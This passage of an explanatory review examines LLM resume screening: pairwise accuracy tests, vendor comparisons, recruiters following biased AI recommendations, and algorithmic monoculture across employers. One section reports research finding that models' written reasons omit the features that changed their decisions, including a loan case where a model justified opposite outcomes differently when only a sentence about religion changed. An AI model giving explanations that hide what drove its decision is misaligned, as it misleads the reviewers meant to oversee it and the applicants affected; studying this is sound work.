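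The models' errors varied with the type of demographic signal. When only names differed, the models wrongly preferred each of the four groups at a rate of 10% to 12%. When the resumes included awards or professional associations, the rate was 14% for White men and 22% to 25% for the other three groups.

Part of that gap may come from the choice of awards. The researchers gave White men honours from bodies such as a "European Men's Professional Association", which sounds much less plausible than an association for women or Black professionals. A model might give such an award less weight without penalizing the applicant for being a White man. As in the name audits, the result depends on what the signal suggests besides race and gender.

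When one candidate was better qualified, the models overrated the weaker candidate at similar rates regardless of that candidate's group. However, the paper reports these rates as 39% to 46%, far above the error rates in its main results, and does not explain the difference.

### From clear pairs to a pool of hundreds

The effect of a 4% error rate on pairs depends on how the employer turns comparisons into a shortlist, so the share of good applicants wrongly rejected can be higher or lower than 4%. Suppose a screener is right 96% of the time and its errors are independent. In a knockout tournament among 256 applicants, the best one must win eight comparisons in a row, which has a probability of $0.96^8$, or 72%. If the screener instead compares everyone with everyone and ranks them by wins, the best applicant loses about ten of 255 comparisons and is almost certain to make a shortlist of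 20.

Applicants near the cut-off are less safe. An applicant one place higher in the true order wins less than one extra comparison on average, while chance typically shifts each applicant's total by about three wins. Luck would therefore decide several of the last places on the shortlist, much as small score differences did in the cover-letter audit by Pagan and colleagues. Real errors also aren't independent. A model that overlooks a qualification once may overlook it in every comparison, so the applicant loses repeatedly.

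A bigger limitation is that most pairs in a real pool have no clear winner. Suppose a job has ten relevant qualifications, and each applicant has each of them with a probability of one half. One applicant then has everything the other has and more in only

$$2\left[\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{10}-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}\right]\approx 11\%$$

of pairs. In a pool of 200 applicants, about 2,200 of the 19,900 pairs would have a clear winner, and nearly all the rest would involve a trade-off, such as more experience against a rarer skill. The clear share would be higher if qualifications tended to occur together in the same people, as they probably do. But the 96% says nothing about the other pairs, because the test includes no trade-offs.

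Castleman and colleagues also treat all relevant qualifications as equally important, which employers rarely do. Models do seem to give some qualifications more weight than others. In a regression on scores from 0 to 100, Roy and colleagues found that in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, the effect of removing a requirement depended on which requirement was removed. With yes-or-no decisions, this was true in only 15. They didn't test whether the weights matched what employers want.

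*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) sets out a way to estimate how much attributes such as skills and daily rates affect a model's judgement. It builds profiles from data on a European freelance marketplace and varies those attributes. An employer could compare the results with its own priorities, but would still not know whether those priorities identify the best workers.

### General models against a commercial one

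Records of real hiring include trade-offs, and employers' decisions provide a rough standard for judging the models' choices. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. It counted a candidate as successful if they got an on-site interview, an offer or the job. All four authors work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and Eightfold's own model, Match Score, performed best in the comparison.

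The main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. If $s_+$ is the score of a randomly chosen successful candidate and $s_-$ that of an unsuccessful one, then

$$\text{AUC}=P(s_+>s_-)+\tfrac12P(s_+=s_-),$$

so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Match Score reached 0.85. The nine general models ranged from 0.74 to 0.77, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 at the top. Paying more bought little accuracy, since Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.76 at an estimated $0.80 per 1,000 decisions and Claude 3.5 scored 0.77 at $21.

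Match Score's lead almost vanished when the researchers applied a cut-off at each model's median score. They measured the results with F1, which combines the share of selected candidates who succeeded with the share of successful candidates who were selected. Match Score got 0.753 and GPT-4.1 got 0.749. (The models passed different shares of candidates at this cut-off, so the comparison is only approximate.)

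The contest also favoured Match Score in two ways. Eightfold had trained it on earlier hiring data, while the general models got only a prompt. And the test data came from Eightfold's own bias-audit dataset, so recruiters may have seen the Match Score when they decided whom to interview. The paper doesn't rule this out. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI in recruitment, explain why this matters. In simplified form, the chance that a record shows an interview is

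$$P(\text{interviewed})=P(\text{seen})\times P(\text{interviewed}\mid\text{seen}).$$

If a high score makes a recruiter more likely to open an application, the score helps produce the outcome it appears to predict.

The table shows the percentage of each group that scored at or above the cut-off.

| Group | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 64.2% | 68.4% | 51.8% |
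| Men | 59.9% | 68.2% | 55.8% |
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Hispanic | 66.9% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 66.9% | 59.3% | 46.2% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% | 56.9% |

For GPT-4o, the racial group with the lowest rate had 77% of the highest group's rate. This is just below the four-fifths warning level, but that level is within the 7-point margin of error. For Match Score, the lowest ratio was 96%. When the researchers divided candidates by both race and gender, the lowest ratios were 77% for GPT-4o and 91% for Match Score.

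Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the LLMs' gaps to "inherent bias", but their data can't establish this. The applicants were different people applying for different jobs, and the researchers had removed their names. If one group more often applied for jobs that fitted its members' experience, a fair screener would pass more of them. The paper doesn't report how often each group actually succeeded, which would help.

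### Harder cases from startups

*RecruitBench*, a Stanford student project by Sood, tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on 1,594 candidates for 18 jobs at startups. Professional recruiters had already picked all the candidates as plausible, and 31% went on to an interview. The test therefore excludes the easily rejected applicants who make up much of an open pool.

On the 470 candidates held back for testing, GPT-5.2 reached an AUC of 0.62 with only a prompt. The AUC rose to 0.63 when the model also saw similar candidates who had previously been accepted, to 0.66 when it took on a persona based on a conversation with the hiring manager, and to 0.685 with both. The best keyword method scored 0.545. With a sample this small, the margin of error on each figure is about 0.06, so the ranking of the four LLM methods is uncertain.

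The gain from the hiring manager's conversation probably shows that the model got better at predicting that manager's choices. Companies chose whom to interview by reviewing resumes, so a high AUC here means that the model's rankings matched the decisions of people who read the same resumes. If those people overlooked a good candidate, a model that also ranked that candidate low would score higher.

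### Interview success and job performance

Even a model that read resumes perfectly would be limited by what they contain. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the authors. In the first, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an interview with an AI. Some recruiters made shortlists from resumes and a keyword-based score, while others also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had chosen whom then interviewed the shortlisted candidates.

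Only 29% of the applicants chosen from resumes and the keyword score passed, compared with 46% of those chosen with the interview report. The difference was 17.5 percentage points (95% interval about 1 to 34). No LLM scored the resumes, so the 29% doesn't measure how well LLM screeners choose, but it suggests that a resume can leave out a lot about an applicant.

Some resume claims are also untrue or exaggerated. In the second experiment, about 21% of the applicants who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. A human expert who reviewed 60 of the interviews agreed with 96.1% of the AI's skill classifications. Tests like those of Castleman and colleagues count every resume claim as true, so a model loses no points for doing the same.

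Aka and colleagues did not observe job performance either. They cite a 2020 study by Cowgill in which a machine-learning screener selected better candidates than human reviewers did, but that system was not an LLM. The closest recent study that Zhao and Wei describe is a randomized trial of AI voice interviews that tracked retention and productivity. The trial automated the interviews but left hiring decisions to human recruiters, so it provides no evidence about resume scores.

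Zhao and Wei say that to validate a screener properly, researchers would need to define what the job requires, test whether scores predict later performance rather than recruiters' opinions, check for errors by group, and compare the screener with a strong existing method, such as a structured interview. Vendors rarely publish such validations. Castleman and colleagues cite an investigation which found that only one of 18 companies selling pre-employment assessments had published validation studies.

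Performance records would still cover only the people an employer hired. To measure wrongful rejections, an employer could interview a random sample of the applicants its screener had rejected, without telling the interviewers which applicants those were. If 5 out of 50 passed, the employer could estimate that 10% of all rejected applicants would have passed, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 21%. With 300 rejections for an opening, that would be roughly 12 to 60 people.

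## Whether recruiters correct a skewed shortlist

Having a person make the final decision protects applicants only if that person would choose differently from the model and gets the chance to do so. Employers often cite this safeguard when automated screening is criticized. In the main experiment on this question, people who saw a racially biased model's recommendations mostly made the same choices. Recruiters at a Danish job portal, however, made a matching system's lists more balanced between women and men. Nobody seems to have completed a field experiment that compares human screening with LLM resume screening and then follows the people hired.

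### Choosing with a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 occupations. Eight of the occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and eight were poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. They recruited the participants through the online platform Prolific and did not select them for hiring expertise.

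For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. An LLM had written work histories for these four candidates, and the researchers used the ones that human raters had scored most alike. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, which helped hide the study's purpose and identified participants who weren't paying attention.

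Participants first chose without help. They then saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order and for different jobs. Severely biased recommendations named both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other. Moderately biased ones favoured White candidates at the rates found in three real embedding models, or reversed those rates to favour the other group. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

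| Recommendation | Model favoured White candidates | People chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the others | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the others | 0% | 9% |

For low-paid jobs, people chose more White than non-White candidates 85% of the time when the model recommended only White candidates, and 14% of the time when it recommended only non-White candidates. Without recommendations, they showed no clear racial preference, unlike the employers in the callback experiments.

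Every valid shortlist filled three places from four good candidates, two White and two from another group, so it had two people from one group and one from the other. The 90% is the share of shortlists with two White candidates. At that rate, each White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview, and each of the others had about 55%. Without a recommendation, each of the four had about a 75% chance.

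This design makes it easy for participants to count as following the model. Someone who accepted both recommended candidates and added one from the other group had produced a biased shortlist by this measure. The candidates were also equally good, so following the model didn't lower the quality of the shortlist, and each participant saw only one case of severe bias, which is too few to reveal a pattern. The experiment therefore shows that people don't spontaneously undo a skew among equally good candidates, but it doesn't test whether they would overrule a model that passed over a better applicant.

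The researchers dropped the 15% of trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, and some others because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526 trials. Tired reviewers in real companies may be less careful than the participants in those trials.

### What reduced the effect

Distrust of the model helped only sometimes. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by 4 points on average when it matched common stereotypes (White men recommended for well-paid jobs and other men for poorly paid ones), and by 49 points when it reversed them. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that people resist a bias more easily when they already know to look for it.

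Some participants took an implicit association test before screening. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words for high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% among people who took the test first.

The evidence for this is weak. Taking the test first was associated with choices about 13 points less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The effect depended on the status of the job, with no reported sign that it depended on the model's recommendation. The test may have made choices less stereotyped without making people less reliant on the model.

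Professional recruiters can also rely too heavily on AI recommendations. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 of them to review 44 resumes each for a software job that required mathematical ability. The resumes came from people whose mathematics test scores he knew, so he could check every decision. Recruiters who got better AI recommendations were less accurate than those who got worse ones, spent less time on each resume, and more often accepted the recommendation automatically.

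His explanation is that a good model gives people less reason to make an effort. Suppose a careful reading always gives the right answer, but a recruiter reads a resume carefully only when the model's confidence is below 80%. If the model's confidence is always below that level, the recruiter reads every resume and makes no mistakes. A better model might have an average confidence of 90% on 40% of the resumes. The recruiter accepts the model's answers for those, and 4% of all decisions are wrong. A near-perfect model would bring the errors back down, so the danger is greatest with a model that is good enough to trust but still makes mistakes.

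### Applicants the reviewer never sees

Surveys conflict on how often a person reviews rejections. The University of Washington cites one in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, a figure Wilson and colleagues credit to Resume Builder. In the Resume.org survey described in the first section, 74% of companies let AI reject applicants without human review. Both companies are in the resume business, so neither figure deserves much confidence.

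Recruiters who are formally in charge may still do little to check an automated shortlist. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. One filtered applicants with an internal tool and felt no need to double-check whom it removed. Another was willing to move the 15% of applicants approved by an AI agent to the next stage "almost blindly", but still felt in control because the agent followed instructions. The sample was small, and the researchers approached 560 people to find most of it, so the interviews show that such habits exist but not how common they are.

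How much harm this does depends on the size of the bias. In the first section's bell-curve example, a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations gives group A 1.4 times as many places as group B when a tenth of all applicants are shortlisted. If a recruiter then picks a quarter of the shortlist at random, the ratio stays at 1.4. Picking by the screener's scores raises it to about 1.6. But a recruiter who judged ability perfectly would remove the skew by picking the best 2.5% of each group. These applicants are all on the shortlist, because they are at least 1.96 standard deviations above average and even group B applicants need only 1.39 to make it.

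A large bias can exclude many of the best applicants, and a recruiter who sees only the shortlist cannot find them. The biggest gap in the shortlist simulation by Xu and colleagues corresponded to a bonus of about 1.35 standard deviations for AI-written summaries. With that bonus, applicants who wrote their own summaries would need to be 2.24 standard deviations above average to reach the same shortlist. About half of the best 2.5% of these applicants would be missing from it.

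Recruiters may also reject applicants whom the screener favoured. Several recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues distrusted resumes that matched the advertisement too well, which they took as a sign of AI. An applicant could therefore be rejected by the screener for writing without AI, or by a recruiter for appearing to have used it.

### Reasons that leave out what changed the decision

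A reviewer who does see an application might check the model's written reasons. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether such reasons mention the features that change a decision. In the hiring part, seven models explained their reasoning and decided whether to interview applicants for a software engineering job. The 1,336 test applications used resumes from the experiment by Karvonen and Marks. The method has four main steps:

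1. An LLM reads 30 applications and lists features that might affect a decision, without seeing the tested model's answers.
2. For each feature, an LLM writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the feature and one that removes or weakens it. Another check discards features whose two versions also differ in other ways.
3. The tested model judges both versions. McNemar's test, described in the first section, then checks whether the split decisions lean in one direction. The significance threshold is 0.05 divided by the number of features tested.
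4. An LLM reads the reasons given in the split decisions. If more than 30% cite the feature, even to dismiss it, the method drops the feature because the model has disclosed it.

Suppose adding a feature turns 80 rejections into interviews and 27 interviews into rejections. The effect is (80 − 27)/1,336, or about 4 percentage points. The feature counts as unmentioned if the model cites it in at most 32 of those 107 pairs.

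The next table shows the unmentioned effects, in percentage points. All favoured women or applicants with names or other details associated with Black Americans. A range means several versions of the test found an effect. A dash means the method found no unmentioned effect, including cases where the model disclosed the feature.

| Model | Women | Black-associated names or details |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
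| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 |

The method also found that QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 points, although the job description didn't mention languages. The earlier experiment had not tested this feature. A follow-up test suggested that the preference was partly a response to ethnic or cultural background, not just to knowing another language.

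The study's loan applications show most clearly how a model's stated reasons can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of an application on the grounds of the applicant's debts and approved another on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. The two versions differed only in a sentence about religion. A reviewer who read either answer alone would have found a sensible reason and nothing to correct.

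The effect sizes reported by Arcuschin and colleagues may be too high, because keeping only significant results tends to exaggerate them. They call these estimates lower bounds because their strict tests miss weak effects, but missing weak effects doesn't make the remaining estimates too low. Across all three tasks in the study, a third of the detected effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The LLM-written versions may also have differed in ways that the check missed. The general finding is still credible, since the direction matches most of the chat-model results on names and gender in earlier sections.

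### Recruiters who improved the list

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 resumes and contact people who might suit a job. Since 2023, a text-matching system has first shown them 100 recommendations, which they can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. They divided the rate at which women in the database were chosen by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

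| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The system's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted when recruiters skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Contacted when recruiters used the recommendations | 0.85 |
| – from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| – from the recruiters' own search afterwards | 0.88 |

The people recruiters contacted from the system's list were more balanced as a group than its top recommendations, so recruiters clearly didn't just copy the system. This happened even though the site hid names, photos and gender in the search results. Unlike Wilson's participants, the recruiters could also look for people the system had not recommended.

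Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce the fairest lists, but the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 is weak evidence for this. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, and the system's own top lists were already more balanced for the jobs where they did (0.71) than for the others (roughly 0.68, calculated from the study's averages). Differences between the jobs could therefore explain most of the gap. The measure also compares candidates with everyone in the database, not just people qualified for the job, and Jobindex doesn't know who was hired.

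Overruling a machine can also make hiring worse. Aka and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Hoffman and others in which managers who overrode a job-test score hired people who left sooner than those the score would have selected.

### Field trials of resumes and interviews

Older field experiments on resume screening are fairly favourable to machines. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, an early draft of the Cowgill study mentioned in the previous section, candidates whom only the machine picked were 14% more likely to pass a blind interview and get an offer than candidates whom both the machine and the human screener picked. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a field study by Pisanelli in which a simple language model cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with recruiters. Both studies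 predate the wide use of chat models for screening.

Most recent field experiments test AI interviews, which give recruiters new information, rather than resume screening. The largest is the voice-interview trial from the previous section, in which Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 67,056 applications. According to Zhao and Wei's summary, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews, and to 18% more people who started work and who stayed at least a month. The researchers found no meaningful difference in productivity among the workers they had data for.

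The second experiment by Aka and colleagues involved 34,493 applications for a junior software job. Finalists chosen with the help of an AI interview passed a blind human interview 20 percentage points more often than those chosen without one, but the 95% interval is about −3 to 43 points. About three quarters of the invited applicants never completed the AI interview, so part of the difference may come from who was willing to take it.

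Ali (2026), in *AI Integration in Hiring*, registered a trial that directly tests resume screening. It is under way and runs until the end of 2027, with a planned 1,304 applicants. An AI tool assesses half of the applicants' resumes before recruiters make a final review, while people do all the screening for the other half. The researchers plan to track retention and productivity, with performance reviews after 3, 6 and 12 months. Only the people hired will have performance records, so the performance comparison will include far fewer than 1,304 people.

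### Which kinds of review look promising

Letting reviewers look beyond the shortlist has the most support, though that support is indirect. Jobindex recruiters could do this, and the bell-curve example shows why it matters when the bias is large. HR Dive describes a working paper on a related idea, a screening algorithm that gives extra credit to applicants with unusual degrees or work histories. The researchers found that this could improve the diversity and quality of the selected candidates. Interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants, as suggested in the previous section, should also help, but none of these studies tested it with an LLM screener.

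Asking recruiters to judge applicants before they see the model's score is a plausible remedy, but it was not tested in these studies. Wilson's participants chose evenly without recommendations, but they never recorded a choice and then saw a recommendation for the same applicants. At Jobindex, choices were most balanced in the opposite order, when recruiters saw recommendations first and then searched independently. An employer could test this by randomly assigning recruiters to see the score before or after they record their own choice.

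Reading the model's reasons is a poor way to find bias, because a reason can be sensible and still omit what changed the decision. Rerunning a sample of applications with one feature changed is better, since it reveals patterns that nobody could see in a single application. To keep recruiters alert, an employer could also include some recommendations it knows are wrong and check whether recruiters catch them. Dell'Acqua's results suggest that recruiters review applications more carefully when they expect mistakes, but he didn't test planted errors.

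## When many employers use the same model

A recruiter who catches a screening model's mistake corrects it at only one employer. If other employers use the same model, a quirk such as favoring AI-style prose can keep the same applicant from getting interviews there too. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture.

Even different LLMs make many of the same mistakes, so applicants may not be much safer when employers buy from different suppliers. Data from one vendor show that real applicants are rejected everywhere they apply more often than chance would predict, but the data don't show whether those rejections were wrong.

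### Five employers and one mistake

Suppose an applicant deserves an interview at five employers, and each wrongly rejects them with probability one half. If the errors are independent, all five reject the applicant with probability $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%. If all five run the same deterministic screener, which always gives the same answer to the same material, they all make the same decision, so the probability that all five reject the applicant is 50%.

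| How the five employers screen | Chance that all five reject |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 3% |
| One model, with prompts that sometimes change the result | 16% |
| Two models with independent errors, each used by at least one employer | 25% |
| One deterministic model, same material | 50% |

The second row assumes that the model is biased against half of the qualified applicants, whom each employer rejects 80% of the time, and in favor of the other half, whom each employer rejects 20% of the time.

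In every row, an applicant gets 2.5 rejections on average, but sharing a model concentrates those rejections on fewer people. Each employer still rejects half of its qualified applicants, so auditing employers one at a time would show no difference between the rows.

### When a better ranking produces worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers too can be worse off when they share an algorithm. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm can rank applicants using its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

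The main result is that, however good the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each of two firms will prefer whatever the other does, even though the firms would hire better people overall if both used humans. This holds if two conditions are met. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each list's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival used a less accurate ranking.

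For example, suppose three applicants are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, each pair of applicants in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. Here the factor is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm.

| | Two human evaluators | One shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking puts the best applicant first | 57.1% | 60.2% |
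| Neither firm hires the best applicant | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Average total value of the two hires | 1.241 | 1.239 |

The algorithm is more accurate than a human evaluator, but when both firms use it and it ranks the best applicant last, both miss that person. With two human evaluators, the second firm assesses the applicants afresh. Neither firm gains by being the only one to abandon the algorithm, because the average value of its hire would fall from 0.619 to 0.614.

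The loss in this example is only 0.2%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example in which it is about 4%. They also describe kinds of ranking error for which sharing an algorithm does no harm. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans, the firms do better by sharing it. The theorem therefore shows that a better screener can make hiring worse, but it isn't evidence that it usually does.

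### People whom every system fails

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the problem from the applicant's side. They call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person, and they compare how often this happens with how often it would happen by chance:

$$H=\frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(\text{system } i \text{ fails})}.$$

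A value of 1 means that failures overlap no more than they would by chance. For the five employers sharing one deterministic screener, $H$ is 0.5 divided by 0.03125, or 16. The basic measure assumes that everyone deals with every decision-maker once, but job applicants rarely do.

In one set of experiments, none of which involved hiring, the researchers trained simple models on loan records and census data to predict things such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same people's records were generally wrong about the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples. The two sets of models had nearly identical error rates, so a check of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. Errors also overlapped more for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by race could miss people whom every system rejects.

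Sharing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had less consistent effects. On photographs, failures overlapped more among models trained from scratch than among models adapted from a shared one. On text, the overlap depended on how developers adapted the model. Two hiring products built on the same LLM may therefore reject different people, and the only way to find out how much their rejections overlap is to compare them directly.

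### Different models, similar errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

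The researchers also had 20 models from five companies rate 60 resumes against 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of the pairs by hand and defined a model's error as its rating minus the human rating. In their regression, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

Being from the same company raised the correlation between two models by only 0.02, which could be chance. Accuracy mattered more, with a predicted correlation of about 0.74 for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the leaderboards, models also shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size.

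Switching supplier may help applicants less than expected, because employers want accurate models and the most accurate ones overlap most in their remaining errors. Models also make similar errors outside hiring. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although the models come from three different companies.

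The resume figure probably overstates the problem, because it treats the human ratings as correct. If a human was too harsh on a resume, every model would seem to have overrated it. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models' ratings, even independent model errors would have a measured correlation of 0.5. The leaderboards avoid this difficulty because they have answer keys, but they don't test hiring.

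Kim and colleagues then simulated a market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same LLM, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter. Using different models therefore left far fewer people without interviews than using the same one, but still many more than independent decisions would. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been unsuitable for the job, and every firm used the same job description, which makes agreement more likely.

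### What post-training adds

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten newer open models from ten developers, before and after post-training. The models chose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked them less than half the time.

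The share of candidates who were excluded rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. It would have been about 1% if each model had chosen at random. Much of the increase may be a good sign, since the post-trained models' choices followed skills, job titles and degrees more closely, and ten models that all correctly identify the weaker candidate will all reject that person.

This doesn't explain the results for age. The researchers changed only names and graduation dates within each set of profiles, yet the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Post-training reduced older candidates' chances of being picked by 3.6 percentage points on average, and their chances fell in eight of the ten models.

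The experiment also compared models before and after post-training, which the name studies described earlier did not do. Post-training moved the models slightly towards Black names on average, but almost all of that shift came from two models. The result is therefore weak evidence that post-training generally shifts racial preferences in that direction.

### The case for shared screeners

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that critics have overstated the danger. Raghavan was also one of the two researchers who proved the 2021 theorem. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job however the firms rank them. Applicants rejected by the first firm can still be hired under a shared ranking, because the runner-up there becomes the first choice at the next firm. With separate rankings, someone whom every firm ranks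 second could be left without a job if each firm has a different favourite.

This is a good reply to the claim that shared screeners must leave more people unemployed. It is a weaker reply to the concern about wrongful rejection, because it also matters who is left out. In the example with three applicants, one person always goes without a job, but the shared algorithm makes that person more likely to be the best applicant.

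Sharing a model can also bring benefits. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, with 60 applicants for 30 jobs, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms used one LLM, because each popular applicant could choose among several offers. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. However, this also means that applying to more firms helps less when the model wrongly rejects someone.

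Accuracy can matter more than variety. Firms in the simulation made their best hires when they used the latest model from each company, even though the errors of these models overlapped more than those of randomly chosen models. Hedden and Raghavan add that human recruiters aren't independent either, because they share biases about traits such as accent and looks. In their own simulations, one shared score that averaged many independent assessments produced better hires than separate assessments did. They doubt this is practical, since someone would have to collect all the assessments.

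One objection to sharing a system is that if it underrates some type of applicant, employers hire few of them and never discover the mistake. Such applicants are more likely to get a chance somewhere if employers use separate systems. Even so, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that sharing poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

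Employers that share an LLM also give it different tasks. Earlier experiments found that company descriptions, answer formats and the order of applicants can all change its decisions. Differences between jobs should add more variation. But the decisions have to vary a lot to be nearly independent. In the 16% row of the first table, any two employers disagree about a qualified applicant 32% of the time, and the chance of five rejections is still about five times what it would be if errors were independent.

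### Employers that avoid the crowd

Employers can also respond to one another. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025), all firms see the same score for each applicant, the probability of passing an interview. Each firm can interview only a limited number of applicants and wants to fill as many jobs as possible.

Suppose two firms can each interview one person, and the top two applicants have scores of 0.9 and 0.6. If both firms interview the first applicant, who would pass both interviews or neither, each firm has a 45% chance of making a hire. If one firm switches to the second applicant, its chance rises to 60% and its rival's rises to 90%. The expected number of hires across both firms rises from 0.9 to 1.5. With more firms, interviewing the top and third tenths of applicants while skipping the second can be a sensible strategy, even though it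 looks odd.

When there are many firms with few interviews each, this behaviour fills far more jobs than having every firm pursue the same applicants, and almost as many as a central planner could. But a firm has to know how many others are interviewing each applicant. Baek and colleagues show that, even in a simple case, a firm could need hundreds of observations to work this out from its own hiring records, so the platform would have to provide the information.

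Strategic hiring would help good applicants just below the top. It would do much less for someone whose score is wrongly low. The model doesn't cover this problem because its scores are correct by assumption.

### Rejection everywhere among real applicants

The best evidence from real employers comes from pymetrics, a vendor that assessed applicants through online games instead of resumes. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics trained a model for each client on the game results of some of that client's current employees, though a few models served more than one employer. It kept applicants' results for up to 330 days, so several models could score the same performance.

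The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average. The researchers treat these as rejections because recruiters were unlikely to consider those applicants further. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, about 3% would have been. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were rejected for all ten. Rejection from every position was also significantly more common than expected after the researchers accounted for each position's own rejection rate.

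Researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of one vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But when the simulation limited people to positions connected to their actual applications, they had to apply to 25 positions to reduce their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

The researchers compared the pymetrics results with the 2022 field experiment described in the first section, which used fictitious applicants. Rejections in that experiment matched the independent baseline, so the researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive to centralized algorithmic screening. However, the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Even employers that decided independently would often reject the same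 weak applicants, so the comparison can't establish how much of the excess came from sharing a vendor.

### Data that could settle the question

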